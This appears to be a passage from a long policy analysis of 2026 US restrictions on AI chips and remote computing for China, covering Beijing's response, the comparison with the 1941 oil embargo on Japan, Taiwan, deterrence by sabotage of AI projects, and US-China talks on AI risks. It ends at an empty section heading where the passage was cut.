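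Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's published speeds, that is about 760 of its H100s, a leading chip from 2022. A small Chinese company could still rent enough chips under that limit to train modest models, but the developers of the strongest models use tens of thousands. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several linked sites.

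BIS justifies the rule by citing military dangers, including better weapons and cyber-attacks. But the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they work for the army, and BIS writes that it will "undermine" their ability to train advanced models. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes the controls since 2022 as part of a larger effort to keep Chinese companies from the computing power they need for advanced AI, for both civilian and military purposes. An official in Beijing who read the rule as containment would agree with that description.

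The rule's origin should also have interested Beijing, since BIS (2026) states in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Zhou Mi told reporters that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington made up its mind. Differences between agencies are a generous explanation, because the treasury secretary also negotiates the truce.

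### Beijing's answer

The commerce ministry responded mildly when Washington moved in May 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through their foreign subsidiaries. On 4 June its spokeswoman urged the United States to correct its "wrong practices" but threatened nothing, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026). On 17 November the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Its complaints were about market rules, supply chains and interference in normal trade, and it asked for talks. The Chinese text, published by the Phoenix news site (凤凰网) as *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026), is no harsher than the English one.

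It also accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. That is a trade negotiator's complaint, because a broken agreement can still be repaired. The foreign ministry sounded more like a government facing containment. Its spokesman said the United States was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries and called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

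The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan and keeping AI under human control, but does not mention chips. The two men may have discussed chips in private, but Beijing chose not to turn the rule into a public quarrel between the presidents.

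On 24 November, three days before the suspension of its mineral export ban was due to end, China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the suspended clause would generally forbid sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and impose stricter checks on graphite. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to American military users remains. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing airliners.

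Observers explain Beijing's restraint in different ways. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent critic of chip controls, had resigned that month over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, then returned after Trump lobbied for him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's support for Huang had reassured the Chinese by showing that the president believed in selling them technology. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai denied that China was rewarding Huang's return. He said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute from spilling into the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip rule went further. The Straits Times adds that Xi has reason to avoid a crisis before the 2027 party congress, where he is expected to seek a fourth term.

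Beijing had announced no countermeasure against the rule by the end of November. It had little reason to hurry, because the rule's main effects will come after the deadlines on the Chinese side.

| Date in 2027 | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The truce expires |
| 19 January | Public comments on the American rule close |
| 27 January | The suspension of China's mineral ban ends |
| 17 February | Foreign data centres already serving large Chinese customers need a licence |

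China will have to decide about the truce and the minerals before it knows how many licences BIS will grant. If BIS approves most of them, the rule will mostly add paperwork, but if it refuses most, Chinese developers could lose much of the computing power they rent abroad. Zhou Mi said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies.

Beijing's conduct is better evidence of how it reads the rule than its calm public language. A government that expected the United States to attack would be unlikely to keep selling it gallium or to order airliners that will need American spare parts for decades. But the party congress gives Xi a reason to keep relations calm until late 2027 whatever he believes, so his restraint is weaker evidence than it would be at another time.

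## Are AI chips to China what oil was to Japan?

So far they are not. Japan's fleet would have run out of fuel within about two years without American oil, whereas Chinese developers without Nvidia's best chips fall behind but can keep using everything they have already built. The comparison still matters because people with very different politics use it to argue about the chip rules. It would fit much better if Chinese leaders came to believe that the country ahead in AI could permanently dominate the other.

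### Who compares chips to oil

The comparison is older than the AI chip rules. In 2019, Washington restricted American sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. James Gibney, a former US diplomat, likened this to the pressure on Japan before Pearl Harbor in Bloomberg Opinion's *Japan’s Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump’s Huawei Ban*. He listed the main differences: China had not invaded its neighbours as Japan had, its economy was far more entangled with America's than Japan's had been, and both China and the United States had nuclear weapons. He worried that such disputes strengthen hardliners, and that an official like Dean Acheson can turn a limited measure into a total one.

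After October 2022, writers drew opposite lessons from 1941. *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, a Washington Examiner article by another former diplomat, supports the rules and accepts that they make war more likely. Ford's *Rode to war*, written from the British left, blames Washington for repeating Roosevelt's mistakes. An Indian commentator in ThePrint warns Beijing instead, imagining Admiral Yamamoto telling Xi Jinping that he is making the wrong decision.

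Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, made the best-known version of the comparison in October 2023. "Chips is like oil back then," he said (Pringle, 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*). Dalio, who has long argued for good relations with China, wanted Washington to be careful. He thought neither country wanted a war, and he named an American declaration in favour of Taiwan's independence, rather than a chip rule, as the breaking point. Pringle's summary of the history makes the parallel look closer than it is by saying that the United States froze Japan's assets and ended talks in 1940. The freeze came in July 1941, and the talks continued until Japan attacked.

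Some people who compare chips to oil mean only that chips are important. The economist Larry Summers wrote in a blurb that semiconductors may be to this century what oil was to the last. EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022) quotes the blurb.

Historians of the 1930s have been more careful with this comparison. The host of ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* saw a "one-to-one" parallel between old debates over which grade of gasoline to sell Japan and new ones over which chips to sell Huawei. His guest, Michael Barnhart, who wrote a history of Japan's search for economic security, focused more on the mistake of American officials, who thought Japan was so vulnerable to economic pressure that it would never risk a war. Today, Barnhart would first try to find out how decisions get made in Beijing.

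Nicholas Mulder's interview with ChinaTalk also covered the parallel between the chip controls and the "ABCD circle", the Japanese name for the Americans, British, Chinese and Dutch who were supposedly surrounding Japan. The Dutch belong to both coalitions. In 1941 they held the oilfields of the East Indies, and now the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the best chips.

Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, reverses the comparison in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. He says the aim is not to cut off China's oil but "to prevent China from becoming OPEC", the cartel of oil exporters. He fears that China will capture the chip market and then cut off everyone else.

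### Chips last, and oil burns

Japan's planners expected to burn most of their oil in the first year of war, whereas AI chips can be used repeatedly. If China could get no more AI chips from anywhere and 7% of its stock failed each year, it would still have about 80% of its chips after three years. But if the United States had started with the same number and doubled its stock every year, it would then have about ten times as many as China. China would keep most of its computing capacity but fall far behind the United States. Japan's admirals faced both problems, because their fleet would run out of fuel while the American fleet grew.

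China can also replace some of what it cannot buy. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* points out that chip sales are hard to restrict because manufacturers make billions of chips, and that buyers can use older chips in place of newer ones. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* estimates that Qualcomm, Huawei's American supplier, lost sales of 60 million chip sets in 2024 when Huawei put its own chips in a leading phone. Huawei also sells AI chips, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with older Western machines. China is good at building the extra data centres and power supply that weaker chips require. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is far better at using banned technology than the Soviet Union was.

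These substitutes are worse than the originals, and the gap may widen. In early 2025 the technology analyst Ben Thompson expected SMIC to stop advancing until a Chinese company could build its own version of ASML's most advanced machines. Renting foreign chips was another way around the rules until Washington restricted it in November 2026. Japan had no comparable alternative, since its ministers judged that living on synthetic oil was next to impossible.

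Japan was also fighting a large war in China and had lost at least half its foreign trade. China is at peace, still trades with the United States, and can withhold minerals that American arms makers need. According to the ChinaTalk interview, Japan's nearest equivalent to those minerals was silk, which the US Army needed for parachutes.

China also could not capture a replacement supply of chips by force, as Japan did with the oilfields of the Indies. The Chinese economist who talked in 2022 of seizing TSMC assumed otherwise. Pottinger thinks Taiwan's chip factories would produce very little even after a quick invasion, because they depend on Taiwanese staff and on supplies and software that American, Japanese and other foreign companies provide every day. Those companies' governments would not want to keep the factories running for Beijing.

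The two episodes are most alike in how officials administer the restrictions. Roosevelt meant to approve Japan's oil purchases case by case, but Acheson's committee refused all of them. The November 2026 rule on renting chips also provides for case-by-case review, so its severity depends on officials whose decisions Beijing cannot predict. If they refused every application, Chinese developers would lose computing power, but the country would not come to a halt.

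### Does denial make Taiwan safer?

The United States and China both depend on Taiwan for advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. People who worry about a war there disagree about whether denying China chips makes war more likely.

Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that China's need for TSMC's chips gives it a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone, and that American bans have weakened that reason. The bans have pushed Chinese companies to manage without TSMC, while the American AI industry has come to rely on it completely. A war that wrecked TSMC's factories would therefore hurt China less than it once would have, and the United States more. Thompson proposes letting Huawei manufacture at TSMC and letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, while tightening the ban on chipmaking machines. He admits that this would "unleash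 China in terms of AI".

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, Thompson adds that China could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles without invading. He argues that this would be China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. Thompson was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Japan went to war to get oil for itself, whereas China would be trying to stop its rival from getting chips.

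Pottinger also wants China to stay dependent on foreign chips, but doubts that this dependence has protected Taiwan so far. "If there is a 'silicon shield' over Taiwan, Beijing does not yet fear it," he writes. He thinks Xi would invade only if he believed China could manage the economic shock. To make that harder to believe, he argues, Washington and its allies should withhold the machines and parts China needs to make its own chips, including some older kinds, but keep selling it most finished chips, except those for missiles, supercomputers and surveillance systems. He welcomed the October 2022 rules as a good start.

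In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) uses his theory of trade expectations to reach a similar policy recommendation. He advised Washington to assure Beijing that China would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, even without the Dutch machines to make its own. He warned that if Chinese officials expected to lose those chips, they might decide to seize Taiwan before their economy declined. Six weeks after the article appeared in August 2022, the United States restricted both the machines and the best AI chips.

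Copeland's evidence that dependence restrains China is mixed. After US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing restricted imports of Taiwanese farm goods but was careful not to restrict chips. Dependence limited China's economic retaliation but did not stop it from holding large military exercises and firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan.

All three want China to depend on foreign chips, but Beijing may not cooperate. Pottinger quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi called for making other countries more dependent on China, to deter anyone who might cut off its supplies. Thompson is probably right that Huawei would choose better chips if it could have them, but Chinese regulators have already told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to sell. Withholding the machines also shows Beijing that the dependence is meant to last,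 which is containment. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, tried something similar with Japan. The historian Jonathan Utley told Gibney that Hull wanted to deter Japan from moving south by keeping it economically dependent, not to cripple it. Hull's approach ended when the oil stopped, because Japan then had no supply left to lose.

That is also the best argument for holding controls in reserve. The writer Noah Smith says in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"* that he had expected Washington to use chip controls as a threat. Threatening to cut off chips if China attacks Taiwan gives China a reason not to attack, but that reason disappears once the chips are already cut off.

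The main counterargument, that denial leaves China less able to fight, is stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. Pottinger notes that America's most advanced weapons run on older types of chip, and China's missiles and ships probably do too. The AI rules mostly don't restrict those chips. AI could improve China's planning, cyber-attacks and drones, but it would take years to change the military balance around Taiwan. China's dependence on TSMC also changes slowly. Pottinger thinks chips are unlikely to be the main factor in a decision to invade, and Chinese governments claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. Chip policy probably affects the timing of a war more than Beijing's desire for the island.

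### If AI decides the balance of power

The oil comparison would be much stronger if leaders saw AI as the source of lasting military superiority. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the fear that the United States could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically certain, but argue that a rival who believed in it strongly enough might start a preventive war. Such a rival would see being denied chips as permanent subordination, even if its existing chips still worked.

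The model of Arvia and Belmark shows how much depends on that belief. In this version, which uses invented numbers, China takes Arvia's place and the United States takes Belmark's. China could win half of the prize by fighting today. Falling behind would lower its share to 0.47 if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and to 0.10 if AI decides the balance of power. As before, next year's income is worth nine tenths of this year's, and war costs each side 0.1 a year except where the table gives a different figure.

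| What China expects | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting is worth, small shift | Most that waiting is worth, large shift | Chance of the large shift at which fighting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will squeeze a weaker China as hard as it can | 4.0 | 4.33 | 1.0 | About 10% |
| The United States will let China keep what both save by avoiding war | 4.0 | 6.13 | 2.8 | About 64% |
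| The United States will squeeze, but war costs each side 0.45 a year | 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.0 | Never |

A small shift does not lead to war in any row. With a large shift, China fights unless war is extremely destructive. The last column matters most, because leaders cannot know in advance which kind of technology AI is. A Chinese government that saw a 30% chance of the large shift would fight if it expected the United States to exploit its lead fully, but would wait if it expected moderate treatment.

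The United States would find it hard to convince China that it would use overwhelming AI power moderately. Patell and Guest explain that an American president might stake money or reputation on such a promise, but losing either would seem trivial to a country that powerful. The president's aims might also change once domination became possible, or a successor might have different ones. Private ownership of the AI companies offers little reassurance either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

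The table's third row stands for nuclear weapons, which gave the Soviet Union the same reason to wait. Fearon argues that they would also keep the shift small, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To remove that protection, AI would have to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even if AI made missile defences nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Fearon intends the argument to hold even for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

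But China's leaders would have to share his confidence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes while each side still has to guess how close the other is.

There is little sign so far that Beijing holds the most alarming belief. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans at most tasks, is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide China's AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley's. The paper also argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, which could take time or fail.

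The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* calls the timeline for transformative AI the core of the debate. If transformative AI is two or three years away, US chip controls could limit China's use of it at the decisive moment, but if it takes a decade or more, China has time to build its own chips. The case for the controls is therefore strongest on a short timeline, but that is also when China would face the largest and fastest loss of power.

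Even if China feared decline, it would also need to believe that an attack would work. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack requires a state both to expect a large shift in power and to think force is a cost-effective way to prevent its decline. Destroying TSMC's factories would cut off new chips, but those already in American data centres would keep running. Because chips last, the United States could keep much of its lead for years, which weakens the motive Thompson describes.

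The country leading in AI may be more likely to attack than the one behind. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, argues that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that Washington rehearse how it might block a Chinese AGI project, and Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, has said the options should include strikes on Chinese data centres. This is not American policy, but a Chinese analyst could cite it as evidence that chip controls are the first stage of something worse, and would have more evidence for that view than in 2022.

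### Deterrence by sabotage

One response to these dangers is to make any attempt at AI dominance fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival would either dominate everyone or lose control of the AI. Expecting sabotage, neither state would try to build it.

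*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly severe measures. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers, then secretly corrupt their data or make their chips fail more often. Next would come open cyber-attacks on cooling systems and power stations, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that the threat of it already acts as a deterrent. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

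To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other where different acts fall on the escalation ladder, and to improve their cyber-attacks so they don't have to use missiles. They would put data centres far from cities and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want tight control of AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

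Under the proposal's reasoning, an American crash programme for superintelligence, which a congressional commission has recommended, would invite an attack from a state afraid of losing the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing a war game in which countries that were losing the race regularly went to war. On this view, restricting China's chips would not secure a lasting American monopoly, because China would sabotage the American project before it was finished.

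Critics doubt that the standoff would stay limited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI may improve security until covert sabotage and cyber-attacks stop working. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, making the standoff dangerously unstable. Mueller notes that a state cannot easily deter covert attacks by threatening retaliation, because it may not know who carried them out. Governments would also have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's next model was the dangerous one, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable.

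Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, as a model of covert sabotage, but Iran built more centrifuges afterwards. Israel and the United States began bombing Iran's enrichment plants three months after the MAIM proposal appeared. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a conflict that was not about AI development. A government that lost a data centre in such a war might not be able to tell whether the attacker was trying to stop its AI project.

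Others would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. A 2026 RAND paper on "AGI Rideout" proposes protecting the American AI industry and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks has asserted elsewhere that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest fault him for not considering whether they could build that trust deliberately. A defender of MAIM could answer that trust takes years to build and that the technology may arrive sooner.

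Hendrycks and colleagues start their example escalation ladder at espionage and leave out export controls, which China already faces. A Chinese planner who accepted the reasoning behind sabotage might put the chip rules on the lowest rung because, like sabotage, they slow a rival's AI development. The planner would then see an unexplained failure in a Chinese data centre as a further escalation.

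## How could compute restrictions be announced and designed to lower the risk?

Washington could lower the risk most by saying what would end each restriction on chips and computing power, then lifting it when China complied. This practice has the best historical support of the six, but the main chip rules don't include it. American officials have tried versions of the other five since 2022 and reversed some of them within months.

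### Exits that worked

A rule could include an exit condition in a single clause. BIS, the US export control office, could promise licences to any Chinese data centre that met listed terms, or let a limit lapse on a fixed date unless officials renewed it. The main rules contain nothing like this. When Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to ease the controls. She told reporters she had refused because Washington did not negotiate over national security. Her position was consistent, but it implied that nothing China did would restore its access to the chips, which suggests that the aim is containment.

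BIS was more flexible about a smaller problem. Its officials visit foreign buyers to check whether they are using controlled goods as promised, and China had often delayed these visits. On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the chip rules, BIS announced that it would put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the company's government blocked a check for 60 days, and could blacklist the company after another 60 days. Beijing began letting the officials in. BIS took 25 Chinese organisations off the unverified list that December and 27 more the following August, and China's commerce ministry welcomed the August decision. China could meet the condition without giving up much, and BIS kept its side of the bargain.

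A dispute over chip-design software ended in a similar way. In late May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China, and it dropped the requirement in early July after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. The two cases show that Beijing will respond when Washington sets clear terms for lifting a restriction, but not that Washington would offer such terms for AI chips, which it cares about much more.

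### Why the small yard grew

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip rules came out. In speeches in the autumn of 2022 he promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. In April 2023 he said the controls were narrow and not the technology blockade that Beijing alleged. But in September 2022 he had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

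The consultant Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that these promises are hard to combine. Officials counted chips, chipmaking machines, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns, which brought whole supply chains into the yard. The 2022 rules treated chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced (smaller numbers mean newer methods), although leading factories were already making chips at 7 and 5. By Triolo's count, BIS has blacklisted more than a thousand Chinese firms since 2022.

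Triolo works for a firm that advises companies on China, and many such companies would like looser rules. Supporters of the controls can answer that BIS mostly changed the rules because buyers and sellers had found ways around them, as Nvidia did with its redesigned chips. That explains the changes but doesn't make the original promise of narrow controls more believable. In November 2024 Xi told Biden that a small yard with a high fence was not how a major country should behave.

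BIS could make a promise about scope easier to check by publishing a list of goods it will not restrict for a set number of years. It could also let the limit on chips rise as the best chips improve. Triolo describes such a sliding scale as one of three options now under debate, along with banning all AI chips and keeping the current thresholds. The table compares a fixed limit with a sliding one that always lets China buy chips a quarter as fast as the best American chip. The numbers are invented and assume that the best American chip doubles in speed every two years.

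| Year | Best American chip | Fixed limit | America's advantage under the fixed limit | Sliding limit | America's advantage under the sliding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 times | 25 | 4 times |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 4 times | 50 | 4 times |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 8 times | 100 | 4 times |
| 6 | 800 | 50 | 16 times | 200 | 4 times |

The fixed limit is looser at first but much stricter by the fourth year, even if Washington has not changed it. Under the sliding limit, Chinese planners would know how far behind imported chips would leave them, and the gap would not keep widening. A stable gap weakens the argument for fighting now rather than later. But Washington would have to give up the ever-growing lead that Sullivan wanted.

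### Selling the H20 and the H200

Washington has tried to leave China a substitute by allowing sales of weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the October 2023 export limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for it, with a default of refusing them. Triolo says the security reason was that officials had realised the H20 was ideal for inference (running a finished model for users), which was becoming a larger part of AI.

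In July the administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Washington had used the H20 as leverage in negotiations. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

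Trading the chips for concessions undercut the security reason for restricting them. The H20 was as good at inference in July as it had been in April, and a payment to the US Treasury did not reduce its military usefulness. Officials had one security argument for selling, that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. That argument is reasonable for a weak chip but less convincing for a more powerful one. The trades also make it harder for Washington to ask the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking machines for security.

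The bargaining did have an advantage for avoiding war, because it made the restriction look like part of a trade dispute. But Washington had just shown how quickly it could take the permission away. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing knows Washington could cut off advanced chips at any time, and that a temporary pause does not change this expectation.

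China's purchases support him. Regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to Triolo, American conditions on the H200 had prevented any export approvals by late February 2026, and Bresnick writes that Beijing had still not approved imports in June. Chinese officials were telling AI developers to use domestic chips for inference while considering whether to let them have H200s for advanced research. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent calls the H200 the best chip China can buy under licence and reports a "paucity of orders", which he thinks is because China is trying to build its own chips.

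A substitute reassures a target only if the target can count on it. Washington could make its offer more reliable by granting multi-year licences and agreeing to compensate buyers if it revoked them. Beijing might still refuse, since it wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does.

### Warnings and small trades

Raimondo's 2023 visit also produced the export control enforcement information exchange, a forum for American officials to explain the rules to their Chinese counterparts, which first met in Beijing during her trip. She said it was meant to reduce misunderstanding, not to negotiate policy. That October, Reuters reported that Washington, hoping to steady relations, had warned Beijing of the coming update to the chip rules. This is one of the few cases in which a state gave private notice of a new denial without making a threat. China announced its graphite controls three days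 after the update, but Xi still met Biden in California the next month. One case is not enough to tell whether the warning helped.

Small reciprocal trades have kept the truce going, but progress has been slow. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says China has learned to keep its promises step by step rather than all at once. China has fallen short on farm purchases and still ships far fewer rare earths than it did before the trade war escalated in 2025. Washington can see this as stalling, but a cautious government would also act this way toward a partner that had banned a chip in April and allowed it in July.

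Washington has done less to keep chip policy apart from military moves. In December 2025, about ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales, his administration approved more than $10 billion of arms for Taiwan. China responded by sanctioning American arms companies and holding large military exercises around the island. Neither government linked these events to chips, which suggests that each can keep the two subjects separate. A more deliberate policy would avoid announcing chip rules in the same weeks as arms sales or exercises, and would include a channel for the two militaries to explain what their forces were doing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Xinhua, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November that the United States does not support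 Taiwan's independence.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

The two governments have also begun to talk about the dangers of AI itself. A White House fact sheet on Xi's September visit announces a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

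On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The claims about Shenzhen come mainly from American officials' television interviews.

| What was announced | American account | Chinese account | What nobody has explained |
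|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue, September | White House fact sheet, with the next exchange due by November | Commerce ministry said a first dialogue had taken place | What would count as a result |
| Incident channel, September | Fact sheet, then Bessent's speech | Announced by Beijing too | Which incidents qualify, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump, to NBC | Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, with no mention of guardrails | What "minimum" means |
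| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent, to CNBC | Xi said AI must stay under human control, with no mention of armed forces | How either side could check |

These accounts describe statements, a fact sheet and interviews, but mention no signed agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump admitted the two leaders had not discussed what the guardrails would be. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted, more than a week after the summit, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Biden and Xi's November 2024 commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons is better documented, because both governments published it.

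The United States and China have barely begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry described a September meeting in New York between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), but officials had already held one in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes still described the next round as due (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The two presidents then talked in Shenzhen, but it is not clear that either government counts their conversation as that round.

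An incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese data centre failed without explanation, officials in Beijing could ask Washington about it before concluding it was sabotage. The channel would work best for accidents, since a government that had committed sabotage would deny it. It would also leave the chip rules unchanged, and Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

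### The November rule

Against the six practices, the November 2026 rule on renting chips does best on scope and worst on exits. It sets a numerical threshold, exempts recommender systems and leaves small rentals alone, although it covers civilian companies as well as military ones. Chinese developers keep some substitutes, including the H200 and their own chips. The rule names nothing that China could do to end it. Its 90-day grace period and comment period give Beijing time to object, but BIS neither asked for nor offered a matching step. BIS released the rule three days after officials from both countries met by video on 13 November for the first session of their new Board of Trade. There is no public sign that Washington gave private notice. Washington did not tie the rule to any movement of forces. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes the Commerce Department's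 explanation that the rule stops companies from circumventing existing restrictions. That was a sensible way to present it, because closing a loophole sounds less alarming than adding a new kind of restriction.

### What reassurance costs

Clear limits help people who want to evade them. Nvidia could design chips to fit under the limits because BIS had published them, and a data centre operator now knows how much computing power it can rent to one Chinese customer without a licence. Vague limits would be harder to evade, but Beijing would have to guess their purpose, and legitimate buyers would stay away. BIS could keep the numbers clear and promise to review them on a fixed date each year, so that a change would look less like a reaction to the latest dispute.

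An exit condition needs something that China could do and Americans could verify. Ending cooperation between China's civilian companies and its army would not qualify, because nobody could confirm it. Inspecting the buildings where chips are installed is more practical, and the checks since 2022 are a precedent. But an inspector who counts chips learns little about the models trained on them or who uses those models. Bresnick cites research on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents that repeatedly mention the AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, so the army can benefit from that hardware without owning it.

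Some members of Congress have proposed that chips report their own location, which would make compliance easier to check. Chinese regulators mentioned those proposals when they questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025. Although this feature would reassure Washington, Beijing could see it as a way to spy on Chinese data centres or shut them down.

Reassurance may also weaken the pressure. Bresnick argues that sales of American chips let China keep up in AI while it builds its own industry. He estimates that Huawei's newest AI chips will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce this year, so American supply still makes a large difference. He sees the controls as a way to give the Pentagon more time, and on that view an exit clause would give up that time. He concedes that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips.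 Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks China has already gained an easing of the technology embargo while the United States has gained nothing strategically.

### If the aim is to stay ahead

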